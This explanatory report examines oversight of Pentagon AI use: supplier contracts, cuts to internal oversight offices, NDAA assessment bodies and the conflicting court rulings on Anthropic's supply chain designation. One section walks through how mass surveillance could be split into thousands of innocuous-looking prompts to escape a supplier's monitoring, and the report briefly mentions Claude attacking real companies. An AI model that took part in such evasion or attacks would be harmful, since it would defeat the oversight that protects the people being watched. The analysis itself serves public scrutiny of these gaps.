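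OpenAI says this cannot happen because its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this claim. A sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, so the Pentagon would have trouble avoiding those testing requirements by issuing a new directive. The sentence about human control has no date, and neither do the references to "applicable law" and "applicable DoD directives", which a lawyer could read as meaning whatever applies at the time. An unpublished clause may specify which versions apply.

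Even a rule fixed in a contract lasts only as long as the contract. OpenAI's original agreement, which the February deal expanded, was for two years from mid-2025, so the Pentagon may soon be able to negotiate new terms.

OpenAI's second argument about weapons does not depend on policy. The company says a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device itself, whereas OpenAI's models stay in the cloud. The argument makes sense for a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio. It is less convincing for a model that chooses targets from a data center and sends the targets to drones that are still connected.

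### From the contract to an analyst's query

A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" could fail without anyone openly defying it. For example, suppose an analyst at a military command wants to know who keeps attending protests outside its bases, and uses a contractor's platform with a supplier's model installed.

1. The supplier and the contractor sign terms that include the ban. The supplier knows the exact wording.
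2. The contractor sells the Pentagon access to its platform under a separate contract. The supplier may not know whether the ban appears there, or in what words.
3. The contractor installs the model on a classified network. A supplier in Anthropic's position loses sight of it here.
4. The analyst marks an area on a map. The platform turns this into a prompt and attaches the records of 200 phones, with advertising IDs in place of names, asking which ones keep returning. A supplier that hosts the model could still read this prompt, but it would see only codes and coordinates.
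5. The platform sends the next 200 records, and then the next. After 5,000 prompts the model has processed a million phones, though no single prompt looks like mass surveillance. The supplier would notice only if it kept records and counted across prompts.
6. The platform matches the codes to names with ordinary database software and saves a list. The model has no part in this step, so even a cloud supplier sees nothing.

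The contractor could observe almost all of this, but the Pentagon pays it to make the platform useful. A supplier that wants its ban to work therefore has to bargain with the contractor to keep records and report from them.

If OpenAI did notice the pattern, it would have to decide whether the use was "consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* says that authorized agencies and oversight bodies should decide whether government conduct is lawful. That is a reasonable view of a company's role in a democracy, but it may mean that OpenAI has to ask the Pentagon whether the Pentagon has broken the contract.

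A supplier's terms can also fail when a government gets the supplier's models through another company. According to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, OpenAI prohibited military use in 2023, but the Pentagon reportedly used its models through the Azure cloud of Microsoft, which had a license to the technology and different policies.

Sometimes no military contract is involved. WIRED reported in October that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude account to an unclassified Pentagon network for about two months, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit.

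### What companies have done before

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested Project Maven, which used the company's AI to analyze drone video for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025. In 2026, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, signed a letter opposing the classified deal. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

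Employees had more influence in 2018, when few companies could do the work and Google had little to lose by leaving. By 2026 Google could point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms, and it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Internal objections still have some effect. Tom's Hardware reported that in February Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

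OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, and within about two years it was supplying classified networks. Its July 2026 principles again rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, and they apply to its existing Pentagon work. The principles may well last longer than the old ban, since OpenAI gives up much less revenue by keeping them. But OpenAI wrote them itself and can change them without anyone else's agreement.

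Microsoft is the best example of a supplier acting on a breach. In May 2025 it said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August The Guardian and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft investigated again, found support for parts of the report in its own business records, and in September cut off some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

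Microsoft could enforce its limits there because it ran the servers and could find evidence in its own records without reading the customer's files. But it relied on journalists and their sources to know where to look, and The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data elsewhere. On an American classified network, a supplier would have fewer records to examine, sources would risk prison, and the customer could retaliate in ways that Israel could not.

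### Who decides inside the companies

At Anthropic, Amodei negotiated with the Pentagon by email, and he and the head of policy, Sarah Heck, attended the February meeting with Hegseth. The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it designed to elect a majority of its board so that people with no stake in its profits could influence its direction. The trust could in principle replace directors who abandoned the two exceptions, but that would be a slow response to one misuse. The California court's account of the negotiations does not mention the trust.

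OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board, and a safety committee can delay the release of a model. This arrangement is better suited to deciding whether a new model is too dangerous to launch than to settling a dispute over how one military office uses a model released months ago. Neither company has publicly described a body that could hear such a dispute and overrule the chief executive. OpenAI does expect to join a Pentagon working group with other AI labs and cloud providers, but it describes the group as a forum for dialogue.

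Microsoft, another of the eight suppliers, has drafted limits for the model itself. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model that follows such rules should be less likely to attack the wrong target on its own initiative. The code would do less to prevent forbidden surveillance that an official deliberately orders, unless other rules required the model to refuse. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

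The companies have recruited people who know the government well. Paul Nakasone, who formerly led Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, was deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary. Anthropic hired a former Palantir employee as its contact for intelligence agencies, according to Poulson. Ramasamy previously ran government AI projects at Amazon.

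Such people would recognize an unusual request faster than a typical software engineer. But much of their experience is in winning and carrying out government work. Poulson reports that OpenAI did not respond when asked how it had handled possible conflicts of interest over Nakasone before it won a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, which Nakasone used to lead.

OpenAI brought in specialist legal advice late. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes national security partnership principles for government AI use*, David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division and an expert on surveillance law, helped develop the July principles, which also drew on employee listening sessions. By then the Pentagon contract was more than four months old. The Decoder reported that in March, while adding the surveillance clauses, Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI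 did not yet fully understand which safeguards a secure deployment needs.

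## Whether the executive branch can check its own use

A government lawyer or inspector with the right clearance can read the records of a strange query and question the analyst who wrote it, while a supplier that spots the query usually has to ask the customer to explain it. The executive's case for setting its own limits relies heavily on these lawyers and inspectors, because a ban on unlawful surveillance achieves little if nobody inside the agency is looking for violations.

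To catch misuse, an internal office needs the authority to see records, enough staff who understand the technology, and some protection from the officials whose work it reviews. Since January 2025, the administration has removed the leaders of several of these offices, cut the staff of others, and put the Pentagon's AI office under the official responsible for speeding up AI adoption.

### Lawyers, inspectors and privacy officials

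Military lawyers, or judge advocates, advise commanders on whether an operation is lawful, so they often hear about a doubtful plan before anyone carries it out. Federal law forbids others in the Defense Department from interfering with that advice. But a commander can reject it, and the administration can replace the most senior lawyers. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. A captain who advises a targeting team can still object to a strike, but now has more reason to worry about the consequences of objecting.

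The Pentagon has also lent military lawyers to civilian jobs, for example as temporary immigration judges. Novelly (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed* that a proposal in the Senate's defense bill to investigate the practice had support from both parties. These lawyers cannot review weapons while on loan, and Hegseth wants reviews of counter-drone weapons to take no more than 10 days.

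The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents, investigate whistleblower complaints and publish findings, but cannot order anyone to stop. The defense secretary can block an investigation that touches on operational plans or intelligence, but must explain why to Congress. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the inspector general, along with more than a dozen at other agencies, without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. The office has still kept some independence. In May 2026 it reported that the department had started to shut down a civilian-protection program required by law.

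Congress also requires the Pentagon and the main intelligence agencies to have privacy and civil liberties officers. Such an officer could question a purchase of location data before the agency pays for it. But the officer works for the head of the agency, who can ignore the advice. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's privacy staff has shrunk since 2025.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is more independent because it is separate from the agencies it reviews, and it can read their classified files. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, but in January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one. Even a full board can only give advice, and its work is limited to counterterrorism, so a Pentagon project to profile people who protest outside military bases might fall outside its authority.

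The fiscal 2026 NDAA also requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, fairness and lawfulness of its AI systems, and a separate section orders testing standards for common uses (Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). If the agencies comply, an inspector would at least have a list of systems to start from. That would be an improvement on 2022, when the same agencies did not know how much purchased data they held.

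### The operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions before troops depend on them. The office is separate from the military services that buy the weapons, which matters because the people running a program have little incentive to report its failures, such as software that cannot recognize a tank in snow.

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. He cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30, eliminated all but one of its senior executive positions and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. The office issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October, before a temporary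 funding law paused layoffs across the government. Staffing has since partly recovered.

The office had 173 weapon programs to oversee in 2025, which was about 1.4 per post with 126 civilian posts and would have been almost six with 30. These ratios are rough because they count administrative staff and leave out military officers. But the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the people who assess individual programs said they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented flaws. They also had trouble getting test data for about two months, when work stopped on a support contract.

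Some of these staff worried that the services could avoid certain tests by using a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. Congress is partly responsible for the push for speed, because the fiscal 2026 NDAA created a quicker testing route for new software programs. The same act also protects certain red teams, which test a system by attacking it. The defense secretary cannot eliminate them without giving Congress a certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

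Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers to AI, including those in test and evaluation, are "now treated as operational risks". This is reasonable where one test merely repeats another. But Anthropic's checks missed the flaws that later led Claude to attack real companies, so a buyer has good reason to test frontier models independently.

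Even a fully staffed test office would miss most misuse, because it tests whether weapons work, and a system can work perfectly while being used for a forbidden search.

### The civilian-harm offices

In 2022, after scrutiny of civilian deaths in US strikes, the Pentagon started a program to track, investigate and reduce civilian harm. The law requires the Pentagon to maintain one part of the program, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

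The department asked Congress to repeal that requirement in May 2025, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). A year later the requirement was still in force, but the inspector general found that meetings had stopped, staff had left or moved to other work, and some funding had ended, even though nobody had formally decided the program's future. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that reorganization had caused some of the disruption, but Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, did not believe him.

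The staffing figures support Smith's interpretation. The center shrank from 40 employees to nine in early 2025, and the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which runs operations in Iran, was down to one person, according to reporting by The Intercept summarized in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. The center's remaining staff said they were not allowed to investigate incidents such as the strike on the girls' school in Minab.

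A defense official said that the Maven system gives civilians a "better layer of protection". Maven might well catch some errors before a strike, but it also helps troops choose the targets, so it is not an independent check on those choices. Someone also has to investigate after a strike to find out who died and why.

This case is relevant to proposals for Congress to put limits on AI into law. Congress had required the center by statute, but the department cut more than three-quarters of the center's staff while the statute was in force.

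### The Pentagon's AI office

Until August 2025, the head of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office reported directly to the deputy defense secretary. On August 14, the deputy secretary placed the office under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Some analysts feared that the change would sideline the office. Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had helped the office move much more quickly.

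Both could be right, because the office supplies AI to the military and is also supposed to make sure that the military uses it responsibly. Hegseth's January strategy ordered the office to measure how fast the main AI projects deploy, with monthly reports to the under secretary, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). On November 18, 2026, the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. The announcement, reproduced by Soldier Systems (2026), describes its job as putting AI tools "in the hands of warfighters at speed and scale". Michael's organization also contains the Barrier Removal Board, so the same under secretary is in charge of deploying AI quickly, waiving rules that slow it down and checking that it is fit to use.

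In 2023, the office's Responsible AI Division received authority to hire 10 people, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganization. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

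The division also runs a working council for AI officials from across the department. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during that time that working together could have eased. The council can help when offices interpret the same guidance differently, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

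The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing shortage and write a charter for the council, but had done neither by October 22, KJZZ reported. Six of the 10 project officials GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations, so some developers are looking for problems. But the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, about 100 for each person in the division.

GAO's recommendation that the Pentagon define and identify its AI workforce also remains open. The Pentagon responded with a plan in August 2024. Until it finishes defining and identifying that workforce, it will struggle to say how many of its people can test a frontier model.

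### The two bodies Congress ordered

The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which became law on December 18, 2025, ordered the Pentagon to create a team to assess its AI models (section 1533) and a senior committee to plan for more advanced AI (section 1535).

| Date | Requirement | Section |
|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Set up the steering committee | 1535 |
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the assessment team | 1533 |
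| January 1, 2027 | Choose lead organizations for different kinds of AI use | 1533 |
| January 31, 2027 | Send the steering committee's report to Congress | 1535 |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the standard assessment framework | 1533 |
| December 31, 2027 | Steering committee ends | 1535 |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing major AI systems | 1533 |

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires the framework to include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also develop a process for reviewing and approving particular uses of AI models. This could be its most important duty, because it could give the Pentagon a regular way to reject a use even when the model works well.

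However, the section sets no passing score, forbids no use, and does not specify what happens to a system that does badly. It also makes the chief digital and AI officer head of the team, so the official who supplies many of the tools will lead their assessment. Kraus thinks the Pentagon might apply the framework with less concern for safety than the text suggests.

A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it affects an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Systems used only for research or testing do not count. GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months, according to ExecutiveGov, so it easily meets the threshold for users, but a model that 40 analysts use to choose targets would not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few users. A system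 with few users could also harm many people, since a single analyst with a frontier model could profile a million people.

The steering committee has much more senior members. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and several under secretaries sit on it. Its main subject is AI more advanced than any that exists today, so it is unlikely to investigate how an office is using a current model. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee's strategy to include guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" as far as practical, and to consider how people could override AI. The Pentagon has to publish the unclassified part of the committee's report.

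The committee only has to meet once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before the report is due. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but puts off the harder disagreements.

As of June 30, 2026, three months after the deadline for creating the steering committee, no public document showed whether it existed. By early December, there still seems to have been no public confirmation of the committee or the assessment team. The Pentagon may have set up both, since the law does not require it to announce them. It must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of creating the assessment team, so their members should know whether that team exists.

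### Two years to assess a model

Hegseth's target is to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. A model released on the day the NDAA became law could therefore have reached troops in January 2026, almost two years before the deadline for assessing major systems. Courtney describes the act's requirements as binding in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, so a program manager has to satisfy both Congress and Hegseth.

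Few models stay current for that long. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was available in June 2026, and the company had released Mythos 5.2 by early December. At roughly one version every three months, a single supplier would release about eight versions between the passage of the act and January 2028. The framework must include time periods for validating models, so the assessment team could require a new test after each major update, but the team would need many more testers to keep up.

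The Pentagon could adopt rules about use without waiting for any assessment. For example, it could require a second official to approve any search covering more than 1,000 people in the United States.

The government has moved faster when checking companies' models. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that on June 2, 2026, Trump asked developers to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In June the administration also imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, then lifted the controls by the end of the month.

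The Pentagon could save time by using such reviews, because section 1533 lets it rely on other agencies' assessments. But testing a model's capabilities before release cannot show what officials will later ask it to do.

A Senate bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand has the same limitation, since it would tell the Pentagon more about its suppliers without telling anyone more about the Pentagon's own use of AI models. The bill would require large AI contractors to report the theft of a model to the Pentagon within 72 hours and worrying behavior by a model within seven days, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

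### Commanders, testing and training

The administration's main answer is that commanders remain accountable. NSPM-11, the June White House memorandum, makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use "at every level of command". This answer has merit because a commander knows the mission, can stop an operation immediately and can lose a career over an unlawful order, while an inspector in Washington may hear about the operation months later.

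But the commander may be the one who wants the surveillance or wants targets approved faster. Someone else then has to find out about any misuse before the commander can be held accountable. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) points out that the memorandum creates no dedicated oversight mechanism or reporting requirement to enforce its ban on unlawful surveillance.

The memorandum also tells agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit technical staff. By October 3, officials were supposed to submit standard testing methods, develop an AI curriculum for national security staff and start setting up a reserve of outside experts. There is little public evidence that they have done so, though the testing methods may be classified. According to Small Wars Journal, slow security clearances, intellectual property conflicts and higher private-sector pay are likely to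 make the reserve difficult to build.

The military has made more visible progress in training people to build and operate AI systems. In October the Naval Academy announced a new school for computing, AI and robotics, which it expects to complete by summer 2027. The Army is assigning some of its first robotics technicians to experimental units, according to Soldier Systems.

This training could eventually help with oversight, because an officer who understands how a model fails is more likely to question its advice. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that troops need to recognize when not to delegate a decision to a machine. He also sees responsible use and military effectiveness as linked goals, since good testing shows troops what a system can and cannot do.

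In a letter on September 21, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that "recent events" had increased their concern that the Pentagon was putting AI adoption ahead of governance. They raised the possibility that this had led to faulty AI-assisted operations, according to Briseño (2026), in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee from January, when it is due to receive the steering committee's report.

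## What the courts have decided and what they cannot settle

A defense secretary can remove military lawyers who give unwelcome advice, but not federal judges. Two federal courts have ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and reached opposite results. Neither had to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons.

### Two statutes and two courts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth based the designation on two procurement laws. Congress wrote section 3252 of title 10 in 2010, when it worried that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), at section 4713 of title 41, uses broader language.

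| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
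| Result | Judge set the designation aside on August 27 | Judges upheld it on September 25 |

Anthropic could not combine the cases because only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, can review a FASCSA order. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains this in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

### Judge Lin's ruling

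Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed President Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation together. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech, not just that it could have.

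The government argued that contract negotiations are not speech. Lin answered that Anthropic had publicly debated the limits on government use of AI, a matter of public concern. She relied mainly on what officials had written as evidence of the government's motive. Hegseth's post attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". A four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, which gave the official rationale, listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

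The government's best reply was that Anthropic had talked about AI safety for years and officials acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin was not persuaded that the refusal alone would have led to the punishment. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years without recording any supply chain concern. Its lawyers also said they feared limits secretly trained into Claude, and Anthropic would not have removed that fear by signing the Pentagon's terms.

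Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which covers covert acts and hacks, because the company had stated its restrictions openly. The Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters discussed none. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.

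Anthropic learned the reasons for the designation only after it sued, and Lin held that this violated due process. An earlier hearing might have mattered, because the main risk cited in the memo was that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and the company could have explained that it had no way to do so.

The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

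Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But Thayer, who had filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The appeals court gave that uncertainty much more weight.

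### The appeals court's ruling

In April, the three judges hearing the Washington case refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao said of Claude, "This is a fundamental black box," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

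Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. Much of the opinion concerns the word "manipulate", which the judges took to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", with no implication of bad intent. When Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, it controls how the product works. If Claude declines a task, Anthropic has denied the government one of the product's functions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

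Anthropic pointed out that it cannot remotely switch off a model it has delivered. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Katsas worried that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. According to the opinion, Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users.

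This evidence is thinner than the legal argument. The best-documented refusals came from the commercial version at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix. The majority's fear was reasonable, because the Pentagon's own tests could still miss a refusal, but the same fear applies to every AI supplier. Anthropic differed from the others in that it had openly refused a term.

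The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments more briefly:

- **Milder measures.** Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each contractor's uses of Claude one by one.
- **Notice.** FASCSA normally requires advance notice, which the Pentagon skipped because it said the matter was urgent. The majority held that any error was harmless, because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19 and responded, and Hegseth still refused on June 3 to change the decision.
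- **Due process.** The need to act quickly allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after the exclusion instead of before it.
- **Free speech.** Anthropic's advocacy was protected, but the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential.

The ruling's reasoning on notice is its weakest part. Hegseth's February post ended with "This decision is final," so Anthropic's failure to change his mind in June is weak evidence of what a neutral hearing in February might have achieved. About five weeks before the ruling, the same appeals court found that the Pentagon had wrongly denied advance notice to Hesai, which it had labeled a Chinese military company. The court refused to presume there that a chance to respond would have made no difference.

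### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. "Sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" describe hostile acts, so Henderson concluded that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive and deceptive manipulation. CCIA notes that she found support in the law's history, which showed concern about "nefarious actors". She did not think Congress meant to punish a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions.

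The majority's best answer is that the two statutes are worded differently. Congress used "adversary" and "subvert" in 2010, but "any person" and "manipulate" eight years later. The list in FASCSA also includes extracting data, which people can do without malice. But if "manipulate" just means "control", every software company manipulates its own product, and Congress had little reason to mention sabotage. Both interpretations are plausible, though Henderson's fits the law's purpose better and the majority's is closer to the dictionary definition.

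### Two opinions about one motive

The two courts disagree about why the government acted, although both examined Michael's memo. They do not contradict each other on the definition of a supply chain risk. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

The courts disagree partly because they were reviewing different measures. A buyer might well drop a supplier that rejects an essential term, so the contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems. It cannot explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency also had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin was reviewing those measures, while the appeals court was reviewing only the FASCSA exclusion. Her account of the motive fits the events of February as a whole better than the appeals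 court majority's does.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the notice rules, that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier decisions on due process, and that the judges ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

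Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request, as did the former national security officials and Catholic theologians who had backed Anthropic earlier. They argued that the company's position strengthens the American lead in AI, Foretek reported. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court to refuse, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI. This argument is awkward for the government's side because the majority had held that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and played no part in the exclusion.

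According to Foretek (2026), the government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. This is hard to accept because the ruling defines a risk that any technology supplier might pose. The full court does not appear to have announced by early December whether it will rehear the case. Morse predicts that it will, but bases this on only three earlier cases. If the court refuses, Anthropic can still ask the Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

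### What neither court decided

Judge Lin decided that the government had punished speech and misused a statute. The appeals court decided that the Pentagon could exclude a supplier. Whoever won, neither case would have settled whether the Pentagon can legally use AI to profile Americans. Even if Anthropic had won both, the Pentagon could still have done so with another company's model.

Katsas came closest to the underlying question when he wrote of functions the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary" (quoted in Associated Press, 2026). But "deems" leaves open whether the contract authorized those functions and whether the Constitution would allow them.

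A lawsuit over a broken contract would not settle much more. A judge might decide, for example, whether OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance covers a particular search. The ruling would be useful to OpenAI, but it would not bind other suppliers, and OpenAI and the Pentagon could change the clause soon afterward.

### Why the question rarely reaches a judge

To have standing to sue in federal court, a person must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Anthropic could easily show this because it was losing customers. Someone whose movements a model has secretly profiled may have a more serious injury but no way to discover it.

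The Supreme Court has been strict about who can sue over surveillance. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), it held that people who objected to the Army's monitoring of lawful political activity could not sue merely because the monitoring discouraged them from speaking. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702, the law on collecting foreigners' messages. They lost because they could not show that agencies had intercepted their communications or were certainly about to. *Chatrie*, this year's ruling on phone locations, reached the Court because prosecutors had used the data against a defendant, who therefore knew the government had it.

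Challenges to weapons face a further obstacle. In 2010 the full D.C. Circuit dismissed a lawsuit by the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that American missiles had destroyed in 1998. It held that only the elected branches could decide whether the attack was justified. A court would probably also dismiss a lawsuit by the family of someone killed by an autonomous weapon, even if they could prove that software had chosen the target.

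Even if a case gets past these obstacles, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, and a judge may then have to dismiss the case for lack of evidence. The government did not need the privilege in the Anthropic case and filed the entire administrative record on the public docket, but it would be much less willing to file a list of the people a model had flagged.

Judges also defer to officials on national security. CCIA reports that the D.C. Circuit said such assessments call for "more deference". Judges have good reason to defer, since they cannot test a drone swarm and see only the evidence that the parties provide. But Lin quoted the Supreme Court's warning that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". Deference makes much more sense for predictions, such as whether a model might fail in battle, than for disputes over whether an official sent Congress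 the required explanation.

### What judges can still police

Courts can protect people who argue for limits on military AI, even if they never set those limits themselves. Lin ruled for Anthropic on retaliation without deciding whether its two restrictions were wise. At a hearing, she asked a government lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin wrote that the law already forbids it. Congress needs professional debate about AI's risks to write sensible rules, and 38 people working in AI had warned in a brief that the government's actions would discourage that debate.

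Courts can also act quickly on a narrow question. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to issue its final decision, and by then the Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude had passed.

The lawsuits also made officials explain themselves. In mid-March, Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, after the company denied that it could, he discussed only the risk from model updates in his next declaration. Much of what the public knows about Claude Gov comes from evidence in this litigation.

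This protection is limited because Lin's finding depended heavily on Hegseth's insults and on the order in which the Pentagon acted. A more careful official could write the memo first, leave out any mention of the press, and announce the decision in neutral language. A court would then have far less evidence of retaliation, even if the motive was the same.

### What the ruling does to other suppliers

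Henderson described the choice facing whichever company replaces Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If the appellate ruling stands, a supplier that refuses a contract term risks losing the contract, as before, and also every customer that uses its product in work for the Pentagon.

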